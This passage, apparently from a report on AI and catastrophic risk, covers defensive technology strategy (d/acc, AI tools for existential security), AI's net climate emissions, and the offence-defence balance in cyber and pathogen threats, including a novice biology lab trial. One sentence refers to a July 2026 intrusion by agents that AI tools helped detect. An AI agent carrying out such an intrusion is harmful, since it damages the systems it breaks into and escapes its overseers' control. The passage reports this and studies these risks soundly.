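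People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This result, from a large sample, is good evidence that ordinary readers do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, so they cannot rule out an effect from years of such coverage. They also do not cover institutions, which have to choose between priorities more often than survey participants do. A legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed research budget, might still neglect present harms because of warnings about extinction.

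## The case for building protective technologies first

People who disagree about whether advanced AI is a new kind of hazard can still agree that good defences should exist before dangerous abilities spread. Some researchers have built a strategy on this point, arguing that whether AI raises or lowers total risk depends largely on the order in which technologies arrive. An AI system that could design pathogens would do much less harm in a world that could already make vaccines quickly and filter its air than in one still developing those defences.

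### Speed and sequence

Bostrom named the strategy "differential technological development" in his 2002 essay. He argued that a ban would probably not stop a feasible and profitable technology, because the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covered tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and sometimes which comes first. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

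He also listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help them defend against other threats, such as self-copying machines. By 2014 he was much more worried about superintelligence. The scientist Michael Nielsen discusses the 2002 argument in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) and objects that an early superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

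In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. They modelled it on climate policy, where governments have reduced a harm partly by helping low-emission technologies mature sooner. They distinguish *risk-increasing* technologies from three kinds that lower risk. In virus research, for example, a method for making a virus spread more easily increases risk. A sealed cabinet that keeps the virus inside the laboratory is a *safety* technology, because it makes the research itself less dangerous. A vaccine is a *defensive* technology, because it protects people if the virus gets out. A harmless virus that scientists can study instead of the dangerous one is a *substitute*.

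The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In the original abstract of the 2022 paper, they add that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread, as solar power does long after the world adopted coal. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach and recommends it for reducing "specific risks". This aim is more modest than Bostrom's because a technology that reduces one risk may still raise the total risk, as with Teller's orbiting missiles.

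### Defence without central control

Bostrom also listed surveillance among the protective technologies, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wanted a version of the strategy that did not depend on trusting whoever runs the surveillance. He set it out in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin wants people to build technologies that favour defence and don't give more power to a central authority. He called this philosophy "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

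He divides defence into four domains:

- *Physical defence* includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Buterin expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- *Biological defence* includes air filters, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make.
- *Cyber defence* covers attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a bank account.
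- *Information defence* covers disputes where they do not agree, such as an argument over whether a post is misleading.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines how biological defence might work in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day people can update pocket air testers to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one. The outbreak dies out in two months without compulsion. The scenario is fiction, but it shows how several partial defences could together stop a virus that none of them would stop alone.

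He contrasts d/acc with three alternatives. He argues that speeding up all technology leaves the world open to attack, and that somebody may eventually take permanent control by offering protection. Central control is risky because the central authority can be the source of danger, and his example is that governments funded research that may have started the Covid-19 pandemic. Slowing all technology gives up enormous benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

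The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from researchers who expect AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years later. They think nobody could build all these defences in time, so they want governments to slow the dangerous technology too. Buterin partly agreed. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He considers both measures stopgaps, since he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of five years earlier.

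### AI tools for existential security

Unlike Buterin, whose defences are mostly not AI systems, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt focus on AI itself in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, but they think that some uses of AI would make the risk much easier to manage and that people can speed up their development.

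The proposed tools fall into three clusters. The first helps people know what is coming, through AI forecasters and fact-checkers, for example. The second helps them coordinate. An AI negotiator could search thousands of possible agreements for one that every party prefers, and an AI arms inspector could check that a rival was keeping a treaty without revealing the rival's other secrets. The third addresses particular risks, with tools that automate research on AI safety, protect computer systems or screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

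Several measures can speed up the development and adoption of a protective AI tool. Developers need examples of the task done well, so a funder could collect records of successful negotiations, or of bad decisions and their causes. Developers also need a way to score results, and a good test often becomes a target that others work towards. Engineers can add software around an existing model to make it better at one job. AI companies and governments can reserve computing power for protective research. A simpler interface or a trusted brand can lead more people to use a tool that already works.

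Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that one party can often build protective technologies alone. Only one team has to succeed for a new tool to exist, whereas slowing a technology usually requires everyone to stop, because another company will replace any that drops out. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they add that speeding up useful tools makes fewer enemies than slowing a technology does. They thought that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up such tools.

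Their claim is stronger for building a tool than for getting it adopted. One laboratory can write a program that verifies treaties, but the program is useless until two rivals agree to let it inspect them. They also warn that tools for coordination could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion or could lock in humanity's choices too early.

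### A worked example

Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in five years, and that a defensive tool takes four years to build and another three to reach everyone who needs it. If work starts now, the tool will be ready a year before the danger arrives, but full protection will come two years after. If adoption proceeds at a steady rate, only a third of the people who need the tool will have it when the danger arrives.

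To compare plans, the last column of the table adds up the unprotected share of the population over time. Two months with half the population unprotected count as one month with everyone unprotected.

| Plan | Full protection | Share protected when the danger arrives | Equivalent time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts now | Year 7 | One third | 8 months |
| Work starts in two years | Year 9 | None | 30 months |
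| Work started a year ago | Year 6 | Two thirds | 2 months |
| Work starts now; adoption takes two years | Year 6 | Half | 3 months |
| Work starts now; adoption takes one year | Year 5 | All | None |
| Work starts now; danger arrives in year 6 | Year 7 | Two thirds | 2 months |

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim that small changes in timing make a large difference here. Starting work on a protective technology a year earlier removes three-quarters of the exposure, and so does delaying the danger by a year. The choice between them depends on which is easier.

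*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that countries are unlikely to coordinate well enough to delay every risky technology. It says that delaying AI alone might still help, until another year of delay would add more risk from other dangerous inventions than the extra safety research would remove. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also mentions the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and people in the industry told Nielsen that the company's lead would be very hard to match.

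The table's figures are for defences that protect each new user immediately, but some defences work only when most people have them. If a vaccine did little to stop an epidemic until 80% of people had taken it, a programme that started now would leave everyone exposed for about 17 months instead of 8.

### Which technologies protect

The strategy requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Nielsen shows how difficult that can be. A country that felt safe behind a shield against nuclear missiles might be more willing to strike first, and its rival might attack before the shield was finished. An army that had vaccinated its own soldiers against a disease could release it. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as a defence against climate change, but Bostrom has warned against forms that would let individuals alter the climate on their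 own.

Nielsen does not conclude that the distinction is useless. Better aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials clearly reduce risk. The uncertainty is greatest for new technologies with long-term effects, which are the ones the strategy is meant to guide. He recommends that several independent groups regularly evaluate each technology. This is sensible, but a funder may learn that it backed the wrong technology only after others have copied it.

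*Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could design some technologies to work only when used for defence. An air filter comes close because it cleans only the air around it, although an attacker could use one for protection too. Such a limit is harder to imagine for a general-purpose model that finds weaknesses in software, so the outcome there depends on who gets access first and how quickly defenders can fix those weaknesses.

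Even good defences may leave gaps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence while AI remains lightly regulated, because people would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such threats, and an independent 90% chance of building an adequate defence against each, the chance of having all five defences would be only 59%. The paper concedes that defensive work could still prevent some disasters. That makes the work worthwhile even if one defence fails, but it doesn't justify letting everyone use the most dangerous systems.

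### Whether defensive work speeds up AI

Some AI safety researchers fear that building any useful AI tool will bring more powerful AI sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the effect depends on the tool. A negotiation tool might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from work on more capable models, so its net effect on the pace of AI would be small. Tools that automate research are more worrying, because methods developed for safety research could also help developers build more capable systems. For these tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the acceleration against the benefit of having the tool early. This is a fair approach, but it requires an estimate of how much each effect matters, and experts disagree widely about that.

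Defensive work might also make too little difference. Companies will build a tool anyway if it is profitable. Better general models may also soon make today's version obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge both problems and advise funders to choose tools the market neglects and to favor lasting assets, such as good datasets, over software written for one model. A short-lived lead can still be valuable if it comes at a critical moment.

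Others would speed up science in general and worry less about the order in which discoveries are made. *Differential technological development*, an entry on the EA Forum, quotes Paul Christiano's summary of this view: progress has usually made societies better at coping with problems. The entry argues in response that progress has limits. If it does, speeding it up mainly brings the same discoveries sooner, while their order may determine whether humanity survives to make them all.

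*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a mathematical argument for speed. In its model, large organisations use the latest science for protection, while small groups that want to do harm lag *T* years behind. Science grows at a rate *g* each year, and *s* and *o* describe how readily it produces protective and offensive capabilities. AI lets small groups use a fraction *x* of the advances they would otherwise have to wait for. The balance between protection and attack is then:

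protective ÷ offensive = *s* / (*o* × [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T*])

Faster growth raises this ratio because it widens the gap between the large organisations and the groups behind them. Suppose *s* equals *o*, the lag is 20 years and AI gives small groups no help (*x* = 0). Doubling growth from 2% to 4% a year then raises the ratio from 1.49 to 2.19. If AI closes half of the gap, the same doubling raises the ratio only from 1.20 to 1.37. If AI closes the whole gap, the ratio stays at 1 however fast science grows. The argument for speeding up science in general is therefore weakest where AI spreads expertise most widely.

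The model also assumes that the danger comes from small groups, whereas Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster. A better ratio may not reduce harm, because offensive capabilities grow too.

The earlier example shows another weakness. If AI halved every period in it, the danger would arrive after two and a half years, but exposure would fall from 8 months to 4. If AI halved only the time to the danger and the time to build the tool, while adoption still took three years, exposure would rise to about 12 months. The second case is more likely if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion is slow.

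### What people have built so far

Much of the early work has come from donors and start-up investors. Balvi, a fund Buterin helped create with cryptocurrency donations, has supported open-source vaccines, cheap tests and methods for detecting epidemics early. His essay also inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme in 2024 for companies working on defensive technology, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. In his January 2025 review, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and government identity systems that let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. He also counted prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts, as successes in information defence. But companies kept the leading vaccines and many other important technologies proprietary,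 which he thought damaged public trust.

These projects show that people can build protective tools when someone pays for them. Most of the tools address everyday problems such as infections, fraud and false rumours, so people have a reason to adopt them before any catastrophe. It is uncertain whether they would work against a much worse threat. Even with open-source instructions for a vaccine, for example, too few clinics might be able to make it in time.

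AI companies have also built protective tools, but these help only when people keep them running. In the July 2026 intrusion, AI tools helped Hugging Face detect the agents, while OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

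## Climate: emissions saved against emissions caused

Climate change is easier to assess than most catastrophic risks because the emissions AI causes and the emissions it saves can both be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and other digital services, cause emissions mainly through the power stations that supply them. Analysts can estimate how much electricity data centres use from server sales and satellite images of building sites. AI can also reduce emissions by helping a grid absorb more wind power or a factory burn less fuel, but the large figures for these savings are nearly all forecasts of what people might do.

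### Emissions from data centres

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *AI and climate change* puts data-centre emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year, or 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. AI accounts for only part of these emissions. The figure excludes emissions from backup generators and, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, from making chips and the steel and cement used in the buildings.

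Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November, the agency's annual outlook projected 1,000 terawatt-hours, with AI facilities causing about three-quarters of the growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

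Data-centre emissions depend as much on the fuel used to generate the electricity as on the amount consumed. The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American AI data centres and coal about half of it in China, while renewables will supply nearly 70% for data centres in the European Union. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, the IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, which would bring them to roughly 300 million tonnes. The April update projects about 350 million tonnes for 2035, or 2% of emissions from electricity generation. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put the 2035 figure at 500 million tonnes if people adopt AI rapidly.

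These projections depend on two opposing trends. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centres use today. But people are also using AI to make videos and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections limit growth for now, and the IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection after 2030.

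### Two estimates of the savings

The IEA's "Widespread Adoption Case" estimates what would happen if existing AI applications spread through industry, transport and buildings. Better control of heating and ventilation can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5–10% of a vehicle's. A better fuel mix can improve the efficiency of cement production by more than 2%. Together, such savings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, about 5% of energy-related emissions according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The case includes no new discoveries, so it would not count the cheap fusion power that Hassabis hopes for.

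In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated a much higher figure of 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes in 2035 for only three sectors. This includes other greenhouse gases, converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Nicholas Stern is an economist at the London School of Economics, and most of his co-authors work at the consultancy Systemiq.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (million tonnes) | What AI is assumed to do |
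|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,800 | Raise the output of solar and wind plants by up to 20% |
| Meat and dairy | 900–3,000 | Make substitutes tastier and, in the higher case, as cheap as the originals |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 500–600 | Encourage shared travel and make electric cars cheaper |

To estimate adoption, the team rated each low-carbon product on a five-step scale for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. They weighted the ratings, partly on expert advice, and matched the scores to S-curves drawn from the history of similar technologies. An S-curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The team then judged what the ratings would be in 2035 with and without AI, and read the market shares off the curves. On the steep part of a curve, raising one rating by a step can add many percentage points to market share, so the result depends heavily on a few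 judgements.

The food estimate shows this most clearly. Without AI, substitutes would take about 8–14% of the market for meat and dairy. In the most ambitious case they would take 27–50%, and the resulting saving is more than half of the 5,400 million tonnes. Consumers would have to change their diets very quickly, and better protein design is only one of the conditions for that.

Stern and colleagues' estimate for the power sector is closer to the IEA's than it looks. According to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, the agency calculated that using AI to increase the use of renewables by 1% would save 120 million tonnes by 2035. Stern and colleagues' figure works out at about 90 million tonnes for each percentage point of extra output. The main difference is that they assume an improvement of up to 20%. Software can reduce the wind and solar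 power that grids waste, but it cannot increase the supply of wind or sunlight, so grids that already waste little have little to gain.

### The subtraction

Stern and colleagues estimate that data centres will cause 400 to 1,600 million tonnes of emissions in 2035. They apply the world's average emissions per unit of electricity and assume that demand grows at the same rate after 2030 as before. The IEA's projections fall between the study's low and middle scenarios, so 1,600 million tonnes now looks too high.

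The table compares the two sides in millions of tonnes for 2035. A negative net figure means that AI lowers emissions.

| Estimate | Caused | Saved in full | Net, full saving | Net, half the saving | Net, a quarter | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, central projection | 350 | 1,400 | −1,050 | −350 | 0 | 25% |
| IEA, rapid AI adoption | 500 | 1,400 | −900 | −200 | +150 | 36% |
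| Stern, lowest saving and highest cost | 1,600 | 3,200 | −1,600 | 0 | +800 | 50% |
| Stern, highest saving and lowest cost | 400 | 5,400 | −5,000 | −2,300 | −950 | 7% |

The break-even share is the emissions AI causes divided by the possible saving. With the IEA's central figures, AI lowers emissions if people achieve more than a quarter of the possible saving. If they achieve only a tenth, AI adds a net 210 million tonnes of emissions.

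The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" towards widespread adoption of AI tools that could cut emissions, and that their total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so many developers lack the data they need to train the tools. By April 2025, AI-focused companies had received only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups. A year later, Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* described the sector as still slow to adopt the tools.

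The table overstates the emissions AI causes, because data centres would handle email and video even without it. If AI accounts for only the growth in data-centre emissions from today's 180 million tonnes to 350 million, the break-even share falls to 12%. The table may also overstate the savings, because an ordinary timer or a better-trained driver could deliver some of them without AI.

Subtracting the emissions AI causes from those it saves also combines different technologies. The savings in the IEA's case come largely from narrow tools, such as a program that controls a boiler, which need little computing power. Most of the growth in electricity demand comes from large facilities built for AI, including frontier models. A government could therefore promote the narrow tools without building many of these facilities. Even if AI as a whole lowers emissions, frontier models might raise them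 unless they lead to discoveries or help people adopt the narrow tools faster.

### What the sums leave out

*Rebound effects* occur when greater efficiency leads to extra consumption that cancels some or all of the saving. Pérez-Ortiz discusses self-driving electric cars, which according to one study produce 21% lower emissions in operation. They also make travel easier, so people may accept longer commutes or give up the bus, and empty cars drive to their next passenger. Estimates of the extra travel range from 2% to 47%. An increase of 27% would cancel the saving in operation, since 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1. With manufacture and infrastructure included, the study found that the self-driving cars might emit about 8% more than electric cars with drivers.

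If people achieve half of the saving the IEA considers possible and rebound effects cancel half of that, a quarter remains, which is exactly the break-even share. Stern and colleagues leave rebound effects out because they are hard to predict. They note that favourable effects would increase the saving. But unfavourable ones, such as those from self-driving cars in one of the sectors they study, would reduce it.

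*Oil and gas extraction* can also benefit from AI. The IEA counts using AI to detect methane leaks as a saving, but oil companies also use AI to interpret underground surveys and guide drilling, which can make more fuel profitable to extract. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To cancel the full net saving of 1,050 million tonnes, AI would have to increase the world's oil consumption by about 6.7 million barrels a day. If people achieved only half the possible saving, 2.2 million barrels a day would be enough. Extra output from one company partly replaces output from others, so the output added by AI would have to be larger than these increases in consumption. Stern and colleagues exclude such uses of AI from their estimate.

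New gas plants could keep emissions high for decades. The IEA counted 47 gigawatts of gas power planned on the sites of American data centres (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*). It expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be running worldwide by 2030, and satellite images indicated that construction had begun on about a fifth of the American projects. But by August 2026, plans for new gas plants linked to American data centres, on site or elsewhere, had reached about 180 gigawatts, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

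A gigawatt of gas power running 60% of the time emits roughly 2 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The 27 gigawatts would emit about 57 million tonnes a year, and the 180 gigawatts about 380 million, more than the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2035. Developers will probably abandon many of these plans. The plants they do build may outlast the data centres, and the owners will then want to sell the power to someone else.

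*Faster economic growth* may matter most. The IEA estimates that AI could increase world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035 by raising economic output. It estimates that AI could also save 13 exajoules, or about 3% of the energy consumers use, while data centres would use about 1%. If these percentages refer to roughly the same total, AI would reduce energy use by about 1% at the low end of the growth estimate and increase it by about 2% at the high end. The effect on emissions depends on how clean the extra energy is. The IEA also finds that energy policy influences demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

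### Earlier forecasts and companies' claims

Technology companies made similar forecasts long before chatbots. In its 2008 report *SMART 2020*, the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an industry association, estimated that digital technology could save 7.8 billion tonnes of emissions in 2020, about 15% of the expected total and more than five times the industry's own footprint. In 2015, GeSI forecast a saving of 12 billion tonnes for 2030. The world's emissions from fossil fuels were about 15% higher in 2019 than in 2008. They might have risen further without digital technology, so this doesn't prove that the savings were zero, but savings as large as GeSI described should have been noticeable.

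More recent company-backed estimates have similar weaknesses. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could cut global emissions by 1.5–4% by 2030, and Google and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated 5–10%. Stern and colleagues object that neither study was peer-reviewed or fully disclosed its methods, and that companies selling AI backed both. Their own paper passed peer review, but its data are not public. Stern had also made the case for AI in a July 2024 guest post on Google's website (Stern, 2024, in *Green and intelligent*), so his work is not a completely independent check on the industry.

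In early 2026 the energy analyst Ketan Joshi published an audit, commissioned by environmental groups, of 154 claims about AI's climate benefits. About a quarter of the claims cited published academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Joshi traced the 5–10% figure back to BCG's experience with its own clients. Most of the claimed benefits came from older and narrower kinds of machine learning, and he found no case in which a chatbot such as Google's Gemini had produced a large, verified cut in emissions. Google replied that its estimates were based on a robust process and the best available science.

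Joshi's sponsors campaign against fossil fuels, but readers can check for themselves whether a claim has a citation. A claimed saving without a citation may still be real, but the companies have not established how much of the possible saving people are achieving, and the net effect on emissions depends on that share.

### The effect on extreme warming

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At that rate, if AI saved a net 1,050 million tonnes every year from 2035 to 2100, it would save 68 billion tonnes in total and prevent about 0.03°C of warming. Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that the world warms by about 2.5°C by 2100 under the IEA's scenario for governments' stated policies, and by about 2.9°C with only the policies already in force. That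 0.4°C difference is more than ten times the warming AI would prevent.

Catastrophe depends on the less likely outcomes. Suppose that 2.5°C is the central forecast without AI, and that the possible outcomes follow a bell curve with an invented standard deviation of 0.6°C. The chance of more than 4°C of warming would then change as follows:

| Case, continued from 2035 to 2100 | Change in warming | Chance of more than 4°C |
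|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | None | 0.62% |
| 350 million tonnes a year caused, nothing saved | +0.01°C | 0.65% |
| 1,050 million tonnes a year saved, net | −0.03°C | 0.54% |
| 5,000 million tonnes a year saved, net | −0.15°C | 0.30% |
| Only the policies already in force, no effect from AI | +0.4°C | 3.3% |

A small change in average warming can change the chance of an extreme outcome by a larger proportion. But real forecasts probably have a thicker tail than a bell curve, because how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide is uncertain, so the same shift would change that chance less. It is also uncertain whether 4°C would kill a tenth of humanity. On these figures, data-centre emissions add very little to the risk of a climate catastrophe, and the savings in the IEA's case reduce it only slightly. AI would have to do something much larger, such as making clean energy far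 cheaper or changing how governments act, to alter the risk substantially.

### Energy stress and other crises

Electricity demand could do harm sooner by putting the energy system under stress. *Navigating systemic risks in low-carbon energy transitions* (Seshadri, Gambhir and Debnath, 2025) maps how problems might spread. Higher energy prices push up inflation, central banks raise interest rates in response, and wind and solar projects become harder to finance. Job losses in coal regions increase support for populist parties, which may then oppose the transition. A slower transition leads to more warming, which brings droughts that cut output from hydroelectric and nuclear plants, and heatwaves that increase demand for cooling.

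AI appears in several places on this map, though that part is presented as somewhat speculative. AI could speed up research on batteries and help grids handle variable power. It could also increase demand, and cyberattacks or disinformation could disrupt trade in the minerals needed for clean energy. Like the polycrisis diagrams, the map doesn't indicate how strong each arrow's effect is.

Data centres can raise or lower electricity prices, depending on local conditions. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs. Kauf compared American states with countries in Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024 and found that growing demand did not necessarily come with higher prices. Where supply is tight, building new power plants and lines can raise bills. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data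 centres than the grids can currently support.

The energy crisis of 2026 began with conflict in the Middle East, which disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, and the IEA considers the disruption the largest energy supply shock in history. AI did not start the crisis, but it had already strained the supply of gas turbines, which countries needed in response. Worldwide turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, partly because of data centres, so countries that wanted new gas plants had to wait longer. Combatants have also attacked data centres, so the conflict can disrupt the digital services that depend on them.

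The crisis also prompted a response that could reduce emissions. According to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, many countries revised their plans to favour energy they can produce at home, and trade in solar panels and batteries grew. Countries that can afford the equipment may therefore move away from fossil fuels sooner, while poorer importers pay more for fuel and have less money to spend on replacing it.

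## Pathogens and cyberattacks: whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

AI can speed up both attack and defence, so its effect on the total risk from disease outbreaks and cyberattacks depends on which side gains more. Both threats can involve an opponent who studies people's defences and looks for a way round them. Analysts also have no common unit for these threats, whereas they can subtract the emissions AI saves from the emissions it causes. *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study by the UN's disaster office (UNDRR), names biotechnology and AI as major drivers of accelerating change and warns that the pace makes it harder for governments to keep up.

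### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Military scholars first used the term for the conquest of territory and often expressed the balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because invaders can go round it, so spending to complete the wall adds far more protection than the initial spending did.

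Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to software flaws that developers don't yet know about. Suppose a program has *N* such flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and a defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker can then use this many:

usable flaws = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9 of them. If each side finds 50, the attacker can use 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, because the defender has missed so few. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Better AI tools have the same effect as extra effort, so they could make software less safe for a time and then safer.

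This depends on the defender repairing the flaws it finds. The table extends the model to defenders who repair only some of them, and shows how many flaws the attacker can use.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Defender repairs all it finds | Repairs half | Repairs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, the attacker keeps gaining however good the search tools become.

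The original model also assumes that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find, and that programmers add no new ones. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender, but new flaws favour the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think automated searching could help either side in the short term. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers create them.

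Other conflicts may not follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that in a missile attack on a warship, the attacker would keep gaining as both sides fire more missiles, because the ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors. They left pathogens to future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that defenders would eventually win against pathogens. Even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The paper makes this point in theory only, with no experiment to support it.

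People also use "balance" to mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including how tempting an attack is, how difficult it is and how much damage it does. These can move in opposite directions. AI might make petty fraud much more common but leave a national power grid as hard to attack as before, and the worst attacks matter most for global catastrophic risk.

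### Cost, speed, secrecy and spread

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe examine when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The factors they identify apply equally to an AI model that supplies the knowledge.

A defence that works can be too expensive to use. In 2003 a researcher published details of a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, which few owners would want to pay for.

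How quickly defenders can respond depends on whether a remedy exists. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes it completely, but biologists still have no HIV vaccine after decades of work.

*Secrecy* affects how much difference new knowledge makes. Expert attackers may already have it and incompetent ones can't use it, so Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the people who gain most are those who could apply a discovery but not make it themselves. A general-purpose model may enlarge this group by explaining the discovery to people who would not have understood the original paper.

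*Spread* is how quickly a remedy reaches everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing the code once, whereas new locks have to be fitted to each door. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this to organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. The theory that defenders eventually win holds only if they invest in defence. A small clinic that never invests will face better-equipped attackers and get little of the benefit.

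### A laboratory trial with novices

Frontier models now score as well as experts on many written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether they also help people in a laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus. The assessors did not know which group had produced the work.

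In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Because so few people finished, the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few finishers would have detected this only about 36% of the time. The team therefore combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a modest disadvantage. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

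Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

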